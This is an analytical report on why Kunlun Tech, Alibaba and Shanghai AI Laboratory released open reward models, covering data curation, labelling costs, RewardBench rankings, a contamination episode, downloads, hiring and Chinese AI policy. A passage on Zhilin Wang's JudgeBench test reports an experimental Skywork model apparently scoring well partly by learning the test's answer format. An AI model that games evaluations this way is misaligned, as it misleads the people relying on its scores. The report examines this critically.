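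### What it would take to rebuild the data

The value of SynPref-40M is in its two-stage checking, not in the original pairs. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the popular public preference datasets combined, and it did slightly worse than one trained on a single well-chosen dataset.

The first stage began with the 80,000 pairs from 2024. For each pair, language models wrote a description of the task, including how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a short guideline for judging it. Human annotators then made the final decision about which answer was better. They could use search engines and language models, and they had to search for factual questions. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.

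Gold labels are slow to make, so the team used language models to produce a larger set of silver labels. For each new pair, the team gave the models up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled. Several models each judged the pair more than once, and the team combined the results.

The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Where it did badly, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool and sent those for labelling. The number of similar pairs, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred:

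k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the reward model got a pair wrong, the team fetched eight more like it. If it was right but unsure (p = 0.6), they fetched four, and if it was right and confident (p = 0.95), they fetched only one. This put most of the labelling effort where the model was weakest. They repeated the process eight times and ended with up to a million pairs.

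In the second stage, reward models and language models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no further human labelling. The team used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. Language models judged a pair again only if the first-stage model disagreed with its existing label. A pair was kept only if its label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the first-stage model or the language models. The reversed labels for the experimental model came from the roughly 14 million pairs that failed this test.

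An outsider can download the raw pairs and pay for access to language models. The gold labels and the gold reward model are hard to replace, and the gold reward model is not among the eight that Kunlun released. To measure how much the human work mattered, Liu and colleagues ran the first-stage loop without it. After eight rounds, the reward model's average benchmark score was 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the normal process. Most of the improvement therefore depended on labels that Kunlun has not released.

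They also tried filtering with the two reward models from 2024, which anyone can download. People who checked a sample of the results agreed with 71 per cent of the labels on pairs this filter kept and 60 per cent of its reversals. For Kunlun's own filter, they agreed with 86 and 92 per cent. An outsider rebuilding SynPref-40M from Kunlun's 2024 releases would have ended up with much noisier data.

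An outsider could partly work around the missing data by using the second-generation weights, which contain much of what the model learned from the hidden labels. They could filter the public pairs with a released model and then train on what is left. Kunlun's secrecy about the data therefore protects less than it seems to, although this method would also copy the released model's mistakes and wouldn't reveal which labels came from people.

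### What the second generation cost

The paper's figure of $0.50 for a human label is an assumption from an example that Liu and colleagues wrote to help other teams plan, not the price Kunlun paid. They put their own cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes.

In the example, a team has $50,000 and wants to match the best earlier open model. Buying 100,000 gold labels at $0.50 each would use the whole budget. The suggested alternative is to spend $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each and automatic filtering of several million pairs at $0.01 each. But the silver labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for filtering. If the team bought 200,000 silver labels instead, it would have $15,000 left, enough to filter 1.5 million pairs. The general claim that a small company could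 afford this still holds.

Kunlun's spending on human labels was probably of the same order. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. At $0.10 to $0.70 per label, that would cost between $8,000 and $84,000. The total may have been higher, since the paper elsewhere puts the number of human-verified pairs at under 500,000, but even half a million labels at the top price would cost $350,000. These figures exclude salaries and fees for language models, and some authors labelled pairs without extra pay.

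The team trained on 64 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. They don't say for how long, so the cost is hard to estimate. They expected larger base models to do better, but used none above 8 billion parameters because smaller ones cost less to train and are easier to run. They also gave up on generating new answers for the prompts they had collected because of the cost, and could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole collection.

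Nine months of labelling is further evidence that the second generation was not a by-product. That generation was also cheap for a listed company to produce, at least if labelling was the main expense, so a modest gain in reputation could have been enough to justify it.

### What each organisation gives up

Kunlun mostly gave up a head start by releasing its reward models, because it had no leading reward-model business to protect and most of the components belonged to others. The models are named after other companies' base models, as in Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues also tested their data on other base models, including Gemma and Qwen2.5, and it worked well on those too. The releases demonstrate Kunlun's skill at choosing training data rather than a base model of its own.

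Alibaba has more to lose and has kept more back. It does not appear to have released the reward models used to train its main chat models, and the Qwen team described the general reward model used for Qwen2.5 as proprietary. WorldPM-72B comes closest to an exception because Qwen used it in its internal RLHF, but Qwen has not linked to the preference pairs used to train it.

Alongside the base version, Alibaba published three fine-tuned ones. According to the model page for one of them, Qwen's *WorldPM-72B-HelpSteer2*, they were tuned on about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples from public datasets that other groups had assembled. These versions let outsiders see how well the method works without revealing what Qwen teaches its own products to prefer. Qwen would hardly need a model tuned on 7,000 public examples for its chatbot. The three versions were more likely left over from the paper's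 experiments, so they too would be by-products, but of research rather than of a product.

Alibaba's releases have directly helped a competitor, Kunlun, by giving it a base model to build on and a model to measure its own against. Kunlun built its process reward models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, then compared them with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B by having each choose among 64 answers to mathematics problems. Alibaba's model had the higher average with all three language models that Kunlun tried, but with one of them the gap was small, 68.6 against 67.3, and Kunlun's model was about a tenth of the size. In return, Kunlun's models carry the Qwen name and anyone who adopts them is using Alibaba's technology, which makes this a reasonable trade for a company that wants Qwen to become a standard.

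Shanghai AI Laboratory also kept its data back, though it has no comparable market to defend. Liu and colleagues describe the 2.4 million pairs used to train InternLM2-Reward as closed-source. This fits the by-product explanation, since uploading finished weights takes little effort, while cleaning and clearing millions of pairs for publication would have been a separate project.

The page for *POLAR-7B-Base* doesn't link to POLAR's pre-training data either, but this omission matters less than Kunlun's. Pre-training POLAR needs no human labels, so another group with enough computing power could generate similar data.

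Preference pairs also stay useful longer than weights. A team can use the same pairs to train a new reward model whenever a better base model comes out, while an old reward model soon falls behind. Kunlun's best reward model of 2024 had 27 billion parameters, and within a year a Kunlun model with 1.7 billion had a higher average across the seven benchmarks. An organisation that publishes weights and keeps the pairs therefore gives away something that would have lost most of its value anyway.

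## Leaderboard ranks, downloads and recruitment

Since Kunlun's reward models were cheap to make, even modest attention could have justified releasing them. Attention is also one of the few benefits outsiders can measure, using leaderboard ranks, downloads and citations. Kunlun has gained far more attention than Alibaba or Shanghai AI Laboratory, as measured by ranks and downloads. The effect on hiring is much harder to see.

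### How RewardBench scores a model

Most of the attention to Kunlun's models began with RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, launched in March 2024. RewardBench is a collection of prompts that each come with two answers, one of them known to be better (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

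The benchmark has 2,985 of these pairs in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets a good answer to an ordinary request against a weaker one.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists largely of trick questions, where the wrong answer may read well but respond to a slightly different request.
- Safety (740 pairs) tests whether the model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous or offensive, and a proper answer when a harmless question merely contains an alarming word.
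- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct computer code against code with a bug, and correct solutions to mathematics problems against faulty ones.

The overall score is the average of the section scores, so a pair in a small section counts for more. One pair in Chat Hard is worth about 0.055 points, roughly three times as much as the average pair in Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues also included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, but Kunlun reports plain averages of the four main sections. ArmoRM, the open model that labelled most of Kunlun's first dataset, scores 89.0 with the fifth section and 90.8 without it.

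Scores on RewardBench rose quickly. When Ai2 announced the benchmark, the leading model was Starling-RM-34B, from a group at Berkeley, with an average of about 83 over the four main sections. Half a year later, a developer needed almost 94 to come first.

### Kunlun's place on the leaderboards

In September 2024, Skywork reported on its code page that its 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on RewardBench and its 8-billion-parameter model third. By October, according to Liu and colleagues, the larger model was still first but the smaller one had fallen to seventh. The smaller model had not become any worse, which shows that the publicity from a high rank can be brief.

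Kunlun's small lead came from one section, Chat Hard. Its larger model scored 93.8 overall, against 92.7 for the runner-up, a judge model with 70 billion parameters. Kunlun's model was 6.6 points ahead in Chat Hard, which is about 30 of that section's 456 trick questions. It was slightly behind in Chat and Reasoning and barely ahead in Safety. The small margin hardly matters for publicity, because a company can announce that it is first with any lead.

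Liu and colleagues also list Shanghai AI Laboratory's 20-billion-parameter InternLM reward model among the leading models on RewardBench at the time, with a score of 90.2. They list no reward model from Alibaba.

Much of the leaderboard, beyond Kunlun's own entries, seems to derive from the company's first release. In the second Skywork paper, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or similar training data, and they cited their own 2024 paper for that base model. They reasonably present the count as a sign that open reward models have made little progress since that release in September 2024, though this criticism also flatters Kunlun.

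Kunlun is still prominent on the benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). This harder test has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores only 25 per cent. In the paper's April 2026 version, 7 of the top 21 models are Kunlun's. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, is first with 84.1, two points ahead of the next model.

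Neither InternLM nor Qwen has a reward model of its own among the 21. But three of the models, two of them Kunlun's, have "Qwen" in their names because their makers built them on Alibaba's language models. Alibaba therefore gets some publicity from the leaderboard without entering it, through its open language models rather than its reward models.

### The contamination episode

In October 2024 the RewardBench team found that Kunlun's published training data overlapped with the benchmark. Saumya Malik, a member of the team, uploaded a list dated 9 October of 673 overlapping prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark.

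In a public notice, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, the benchmark's lead author, Nathan Lambert, called the contamination unintentional and traced it to Magpie Ultra, one of the public datasets that Kunlun had combined. Magpie data is made by giving a language model an empty chat template and having it write the user's request. These requests should be new, and Lambert wrote that he would never have expected a Magpie dataset to be contaminated.

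Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model that wrote Magpie Ultra, on some of RewardBench's prompts. The model could then have reproduced them from its training data. Some of the prompts had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca. If he is right, they could have ended up in the data without Kunlun or the makers of Magpie Ultra ever seeing the benchmark.

The team's search script flagged any two prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words, so matching prompts weren't necessarily identical. The script did not compare the answers or the labels. Some matches were still too specific to be chance, such as a request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

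The overlap was concentrated in Reasoning. By Lambert's count it covered 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts and 297 of the 984 coding prompts. In Chat Hard, where Kunlun had won its lead, it covered only 41 of 456. That made contamination a less likely explanation for first place but didn't rule it out, since Kunlun led that section by only about 30 pairs.

Kunlun could settle the question by removing the overlapping data and retraining. Liu and colleagues used the RewardBench team's script and counted 5,402 contaminated prompts in their dataset. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra, which left 445 contaminated prompts in the other sources. Liu and colleagues describe these as hard to detect and probably harmless. Skywork did this quickly. The file history from Skywork (2024) shows edits to the retrained 8-billion-parameter model's page by 14 October, five days after the date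 on Malik's list.

Both retrained models scored higher than the originals: the larger one rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one from 92.5 to 93.1. If the overlap had been inflating the scores, removing it should have lowered them. The larger model lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard, but its score of 89.9 was still about five points above the runner-up's. Liu and colleagues also removed every pair with a matching prompt, and the results barely changed.

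They don't know why the scores rose. They guess that many of the removed pairs contained preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. Retraining itself may also have helped a little, because they used a small set of held-out pairs to decide when to stop. Half a point is a small change, equal to about nine pairs in Chat Hard.

The results make it very unlikely that Kunlun reached first place by training on the test. Its data was not unusual either, since the same script found 15,349 contaminated prompts in Preference 700K, a mixture of public data that many developers use, and 2,394 in Nectar, another popular dataset. Malik also listed 65 overlapping prompts for HelpSteer2, one of the other datasets in Kunlun's mixture.

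But a team can aim for a high rank without copying any questions. In the first paper, Liu and colleagues compare their models with others on only one benchmark, RewardBench. A team that tries out datasets, selection rules and loss functions and judges the results mainly by one test will tend to do well on that test, whether or not it cares about the leaderboard. The quick retraining isn't good evidence of motive either, because a team would have done it for the sake of accuracy or to protect its image, especially since Lambert had added a warning to the leaderboard for models trained on the contaminated data.

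The RewardBench team could find the overlap because Kunlun had published its data. A developer that publishes only weights is much less likely to be flagged. Zhilin Wang (2025) argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that leaderboards therefore reward secrecy, and that developers who share everything may eventually stop competing. Kunlun's behaviour fits this pattern, since it published the first dataset and has apparently kept the second private, but it has never linked that decision to the contamination episode.

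### Doubts about the later scores

Wang wrote his post in response to Skywork-Reward-V2, which he noticed on July 3, around the time it was announced. He was shocked at first, and thought that if the scores were real, other researchers could stop training reward models and use Kunlun's. His reaction is good evidence that the release reached the specialists it was meant to impress. They also examined it closely, and Wang soon had doubts.

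The experimental model, trained partly on reversed labels, had beaten every other reward model on all seven benchmarks, including some with little room left to improve. Wang didn't have the training data, so he tested for contamination indirectly. In JudgeBench, one of the seven, the knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted the instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. The answers still contained the chosen letter elsewhere, so a reward model that scored only their content should have done about as well as before.

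The experimental model's score fell 13.6 points, from 80.5 to 66.9, while four other Kunlun models of the same size fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. After the change, the experimental model did worse than the ordinary second-generation version, which scored 70.1. Wang concluded that the experimental model had partly learned the format of the test.

His test has only 154 questions, so the extra drop amounts to about a dozen of them, and he says the design is imperfect. It also counts in favour of Kunlun's main second-generation models, since the two he tried lost about as much as the 2024 models. The suspicion is mostly about the model Kunlun labelled experimental, though it also had the most impressive numbers.

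Kunlun itself had warned that gains on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests. In the second paper, Liu and colleagues find this problem among the stronger models, as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to over 90. Kunlun's best published model of 2024, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on RewardBench by 94.3 to 86.7, but averaged 67.4 on the other six benchmarks in the paper, slightly below GPT-4o's 67.7.

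Other researchers had raised the problem much earlier. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models after RLHF. It was published in the same month that Kunlun reported ranking first and seventh. First place on RewardBench is therefore much stronger evidence that people noticed a model than that it was worth using.

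By the time Kunlun published its criticism of RewardBench, two models by other developers had overtaken its own there, so it had less reason to protect the benchmark's prestige. Kunlun then tested its second generation on seven benchmarks and reported leading the open models on all of them. An organisation seeking recognition would be expected to switch like this once a leaderboard had lost its value, but using several tests is also better science, so the change doesn't prove much on its own. The stronger evidence is that both papers mention top rankings in their abstracts, before they show how well the models work in training.

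### Downloads

Kunlun is even further ahead of the other two organisations in downloads. The table shows Hugging Face downloads over roughly the previous month, with three models by other developers for comparison. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* gives the figures for Skywork, ArmoRM, InternLM2 and INF-ORM. The rest come from the model pages published by LxzGordon (URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B), InternLM (*POLAR-7B*) and Qwen (WorldPM-72B).

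| Model | Developer | Size | Monthly downloads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Kunlun Tech | 8B | 77,305 | 27 July 2026 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Lou and colleagues | 8B | 62,006 | 27 July 2026 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | 8B | 42,101 | 27 July 2026 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 7B | 634 | 27 July 2026 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | 70B | 84 | 27 July 2026 |
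| POLAR-7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 7B | 41 | 23 June 2026 |
| WorldPM-72B | Alibaba | 72B | 18 | 27 June 2026 |

Kunlun's retrained model from 2024 had more than 4,000 times as many downloads as WorldPM-72B, although it was nearly two years old and Kunlun had replaced it with a better generation a year earlier. People seem to keep using a reward model long after it has dropped in the rankings, perhaps because their software already works with it or because they want to compare their results with those in older papers.

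Ranks and downloads don't match closely. INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score of the five models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* studied in detail, but only 84 downloads. The most likely reason is its size. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model like INF-ORM take about 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, while those of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes.

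The older InternLM2-7B-Reward, which works like an ordinary reward model, had about 15 times as many downloads as POLAR-7B. The two models are about the same size, but POLAR-7B is harder to use because the user must supply a reference answer for every prompt and install additional software to prepare the data. If InternLM had mainly wanted a large audience, it would have done better to release another conventional model. POLAR makes more sense as a research project meant to show that a new method worked.

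### Is Alibaba looking for attention?

WorldPM-72B was downloaded 18 times in a month, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to attract many users. Alibaba trained versions with as few as 1.5 billion parameters but published only the largest, which few university groups can run comfortably. If it had wanted a wide audience, it would probably have released the small versions too, as Kunlun did with its second generation.

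There is a scientific reason for not releasing the smaller models. The researchers found that only the larger ones improved on questions of objective knowledge, so the small ones didn't show the paper's main result. This also suggests that Alibaba released WorldPM-72B to accompany a research finding, with little concern for how many people would use it.

A model with few downloads can also attract researchers' attention. InternLM's researchers tested POLAR against a version of WorldPM-72B, and Liu and colleagues compare their findings on data and scale with the WorldPM paper's. Specialists can read and cite a paper about a model without downloading the model. If Alibaba wanted recognition from a few hundred researchers, 18 downloads a month is weak evidence of whether it succeeded.

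WorldPM-72B may also be unrepresentative of Alibaba's reward models. The company has released smaller ones that are easier to run, such as its 7-billion-parameter process reward model for mathematics. The Qwen language models already give Alibaba more publicity than any reward model could. The low count is good evidence that Alibaba didn't publish WorldPM-72B to make itself known, but it can't rule out that motive for its other reward models.

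### Citations and derived models

The gap between Kunlun and Shanghai AI Laboratory is smaller in citations. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, in the same comparison from the summer of 2026, lists 318 citations for the first Skywork-Reward paper, 400 for ArmoRM's and 417 for InternLM2's. The InternLM2 figure is misleading because the report covers a whole family of language models, and most researchers who cite it may have no interest in its reward models. Kunlun's 318 citations in under two years are a lot for a paper about selecting public data.

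Shanghai AI Lab and Kunlun Tech have also gained recognition beyond leaderboards by having reward-model papers accepted at leading conferences. POLAR was at NeurIPS 2025, and Kunlun's second-generation work was a poster at ICLR 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, which doesn't include the name Skywork. This suggests that promoting the brand wasn't Kunlun's only aim, although it may have left the name out because conferences often require authors to hide their identity during review.

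Models that other developers derive from a release are better evidence of its influence than downloads, because they take work to produce. In June 2026 Hugging Face counted four models fine-tuned from POLAR-7B-Base, but one of them was InternLM's own POLAR-7B, so other developers had made at most three. Qwen recommended WorldPM-72B as a starting point for other people's reward models, but the only fine-tuned versions on its page for the model are Qwen's own.

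Kunlun's influence came mainly through its data. INF Tech used GPT-4o to label each pair in the cleaned 80,000-pair dataset by how much better the preferred answer was, and gave pairs with a larger gap more weight in training. Liu and colleagues say that Lou and colleagues, who made URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, also used the Skywork data. If so, the two most-downloaded models in the table both draw on Kunlun's data. This is stronger evidence of Kunlun's influence than its own downloads, but the influence comes from the dataset it published in 2024, not the one it has withheld.

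### What a download count leaves out

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, not the number of people downloading it. A company that starts hundreds of servers a day, each fetching a new copy, can generate more downloads than a thousand researchers. Automated software tests can also inflate the count. URM is old and fairly specialised, so some of its 62,006 downloads in a month probably came from servers or tests like these.

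The counts can also understate use. A team may download a model once and use it internally for years. Skywork also publishes its models on ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, and Hugging Face does not count downloads there. The figures for Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory could be especially incomplete if many of their users are in China. The dates in the table differ by about a month. This matters little when one figure is thousands of times another, but it makes the difference between 18 and 41 meaningless.

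Popular reward models can also become better known when researchers, including those who study safety, select them for their popularity. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* uses five main models chosen partly for their downloads and standing on RewardBench. Kunlun's early first place could therefore have kept bringing the company attention after other models had passed its own.

Kunlun's second generation of models is better evidence of its intentions than the first, whose popularity may have been accidental. By then Kunlun knew that the first had attracted attention, and it opened its announcement with the claim of 750,000 downloads. It had also spent about nine months on labelling for the new models. If Kunlun saw no value in the attention, it would have had little reason to do this again on a larger scale, unless it needed the models for its own training.

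### Did the releases help with hiring?

Direct evidence on recruitment is thin. The papers on Skywork-Reward, POLAR and WorldPM don't name anyone who joined because of a reward model, and neither do Kunlun's annual reports. The pages for POLAR-7B and WorldPM-72B don't advertise jobs. Qwen invites readers of its page to get in touch, but for discussion and feedback rather than to apply for jobs. Companies usually advertise jobs elsewhere, so the lack of advertisements on these pages proves little. Still, a team that released a model mainly to find staff would have had good reason to mention that it was hiring.

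The first Skywork-Reward paper has nine authors, all of them at Kunlun. The second, which appeared nine months later, has 12, including eight of the original nine. This suggests that the team was fairly stable, which could be because people enjoyed working on a well-known project or simply because the company kept them on it.

Shuicheng Yan is the only person credited on the first paper but not the second. The author lists don't show whether he left the company or just worked on something else. They also don't show whether the four new authors, Yuzhen Xiao, Wei Shen, Fuxiang Zhang and Jiacheng Xu, were new employees or already worked at Kunlun.

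The closest thing to evidence for the recruitment explanation is that Wei Shen may have used Kunlun's data on an outside team before joining the company. Someone of that name also co-wrote the paper behind URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which came from one of the outside teams that Liu and colleagues say adopted the data in 2024. But the name is common, and neither paper shows that it belongs to the same person. Even if it does, he might have joined for the pay, the computing power or a colleague he already knew.

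Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to find some of its researchers through universities. *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference paper on POLAR, lists 22 authors from the laboratory and from Fudan University, also in Shanghai. Two of them were interns. Students can get such internships through a supervisor who already works with the laboratory, without having to discover the laboratory through a model on Hugging Face.

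Alibaba probably has the same university connection. Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang, three senior Fudan researchers, co-wrote both Shanghai AI Laboratory's POLAR paper and Alibaba's WorldPM paper, which came out within two months of each other in 2025. Through such contacts, both organisations could meet promising students in the field before releasing anything.

Open releases could still matter to these students after they arrive. A young researcher needs published work to get a degree or the next job, and other people can use a public model to confirm the paper's claims. A laboratory that kept everything secret would be less attractive to interns. This is a plausible reason for Shanghai AI Laboratory to publish POLAR, and it would apply to Alibaba's university partners too. The drawback for the employer is that rival companies can use a well-known public model to identify people to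 hire.

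## State policy and public money

Governments publish many of their goals, so a policy motive should be easier to trace than a recruitment motive. China's government clearly favours open-source AI, but its two main policy texts of 2025 contain nothing about reward models, and the first reward-model releases preceded both by about a year.

### What the policies ask for

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, gave the fullest statement of support in its "AI Plus" opinions, published on 26 August 2025. Opinions are guidance that ministries and local governments turn into their own measures. The main aim of these opinions is to get AI used across the whole economy, but in one item the State Council promises to support open-source communities, wants more models, tools and datasets to be open, and hopes for "internationally influential open-source projects".

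In the most concrete part of that item, the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to count such work among the achievements of academic staff. This could matter for reward models, because researchers at Fudan University helped make both POLAR and WorldPM. Both models came out before the opinions, though, so the new incentive can't explain their release.

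A reward model would qualify as a model or a tool, but the State Council doesn't seem to have had reward models in mind. The opinions contain nothing on reward models, alignment, or post-training, the stage of development in which reward models are used. The closest passages are about data labelling, better ways of assessing models, and the risks from hallucinations and biased algorithms.

The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030, but it has set no target for open releases. Officials who must meet these adoption targets have good reason to welcome free language models, which factories and hospitals can use. Reward models, which score answers during training, contribute much less to the targets.

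A month earlier, a government-backed AI conference in Shanghai had issued the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan appeals to governments, companies and researchers worldwide and places no duties on any particular Chinese company. It calls for cross-border open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology, a term that leaves plenty of room for controls. A separate point on safety calls for more research spending and for AI that is safer and easier to interpret. Again, the plan does not mention reward models or alignment by name.

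Later plans also support open source. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. The national Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promises to strengthen that ecosystem. Its short list of AI research priorities includes interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, which is close to alignment research. The list doesn't include reward models.

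### The timing test

All three organisations published their first reward models between July and September 2024, about a year before the AI Plus opinions. Kunlun announced its second generation on 4 July 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan. Of the twelve main releases or groups of releases up to August 2026, nine came before the AI Plus opinions.

The policies of 2025 therefore didn't start the releases or visibly speed them up. None of the three later releases came from Kunlun. The slowdown may be unrelated to politics, since developers were relying more on verifiable rewards by then, but a strong push from the state should have had some visible effect.

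Earlier policy is a more plausible explanation for the releases. In its 2017 national AI plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, the State Council called AI a strategic technology, set out to give China an early lead in it, and included open source among the plan's basic principles. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, four months before the first reward-model release, though he presented it as a way to apply AI in industry.

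The releases began in the summer of 2024, and events that year explain the timing better than a principle from 2017 can. Ai2 launched RewardBench in March, and Meta published Llama 3.1, which Kunlun used as a base, in July. But because of the older policy, a manager who wanted to release a model in 2024 had little reason to fear that officials would object to open source as such.

Publication dates can also mislead, because companies often hear about a policy before the public does. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, describes how this happened with export controls. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, showed early versions to leading AI companies, and published it in October. Companies could also have seen the opinions before their publication in August 2025. This might have influenced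 Skywork-Reward-V2 and POLAR, which came out only weeks earlier, but companies are less likely to have known more than a year ahead, in time for the first releases.

Of the releases, SafeWork-RM best fits the timing of the policies. AI45Research probably uploaded it after both policies, and an openly available safety tool suits what the Action Plan's drafters wanted. But the laboratory had built the model months before the upload, so policy could at most have prompted the upload.

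Kunlun's wording is also inconclusive. Its slogan, roughly "open-source sharing, technology for all", sounds a lot like the State Council's heading "Promote inclusive sharing of AI". But Kunlun used the slogan in the annual report it published in April 2025, four months before the State Council issued the opinions. Kunlun may have been repeating older official language, or both may have used phrases common in Chinese writing about technology.

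### Money and official favour

In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council also promises more fiscal support for AI and better use of government funding and procurement. The opinions include no amounts or recipients, so they don't show how much money any of the three organisations received.

Of the three, Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most open to government influence because it depends on public backing. Its funders could set its research tasks or consider how many people use its models when deciding its next budget. A grant that required InternLM to publish its reward models would be strong evidence that state policy motivated their release. No such requirement is publicly known, nor is any budget for the reward models themselves.

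Public money probably matters less directly. The laboratory can spend researchers' time on a model like POLAR that earns nothing, which a company would find harder to justify. The laboratory would not exist without the state, so in one sense state policy is behind everything it publishes, but that doesn't explain why it releases a reward model instead of using it privately and publishing only a paper.

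A funder who valued openness for its own sake would presumably also have asked for the preference pairs behind InternLM2-Reward, which InternLM kept private.

A private company like Kunlun could gain subsidies, government contracts and cheap computing. Some local governments in China hand out computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented machines. Kunlun's reward models were cheap to produce, so it hardly needed such help to make them. It could still have hoped for goodwill from regulators, which matters to its games and video businesses.

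If Kunlun released its reward models to win favor with Chinese officials, it publicized them oddly. Officials are more likely to read Kunlun's annual report than a press release from Singapore, yet Kunlun didn't mention the reward models in the passage on openness in its first annual summary after the AI Plus opinions.

Kunlun's handling of its data is better evidence against a policy motive. Kunlun published its first preference dataset before the State Council had asked anyone to open datasets. It has apparently withheld the second, even though the State Council made that request less than two months after Kunlun announced the models. Reputation and competition explain both decisions better than policy does.

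Alibaba stands to gain more than Kunlun from the AI Plus opinions, mainly by selling cloud computing. The State Council wants large, standardised cloud services and supports "Model as a Service", in which customers pay to use a model over the internet. Every ministry or factory that follows this guidance is a possible Alibaba customer. Alibaba would get that business whether or not it published WorldPM-72B, so the prospect gives it little reason to release reward models.

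Alibaba might still want to please officials, who can help or hinder a company of its size. But its open Qwen language models already do this, because they are famous and officials can point to their users abroad. A little-used reward model like WorldPM-72B seems unlikely to add much.

### Open models as a national achievement

State media have treated open AI models as a source of national pride. When the Action Plan came out, *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025), published in the state newspaper Global Times, presented it as proof that China was acting as a "responsible major country" and specifically mentioned the plan's cross-border open-source community.

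By the autumn of 2026, the coverage had moved from promises to results. On 27 November, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The article begins with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, developed in Beijing, which it describes as the largest open-source model in the world. It then cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Chinese models had also led in weekly use for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can access models from many companies.

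The article mentions Alibaba in connection with Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a language model for Southeast Asia built on Qwen and released in Singapore. This example suits a newspaper that wants to show foreigners relying on Chinese technology well. The article does not mention reward models, Kunlun or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The omission is understandable given the download counts. The 750,000 downloads that Skywork counted in July 2025 are about one for every 13,000 in the ministry's figure. A company that wanted to increase the national total would add far more downloads by releasing another small language model.

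Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in the article that foreign institutions now study Chinese open models as research samples. Researchers also study the Skywork and InternLM reward models this way, so officials could claim them as a success.

People's Daily, which speaks for the Party, also gives companies a commercial reason to be open. According to the article, they can still earn money by selling cloud services, running platforms for AI agents, and adapting models for customers.

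### Moves to restrict the strongest models

In 2026 the government also began to consider new limits on exporting AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), published on 8 July, reported that officials had discussed the limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The concern was national security, and powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made it more urgent. On the same day, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought the rules might change soon.

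Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a decision in favour of open weights, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, even where the two conflict, and Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

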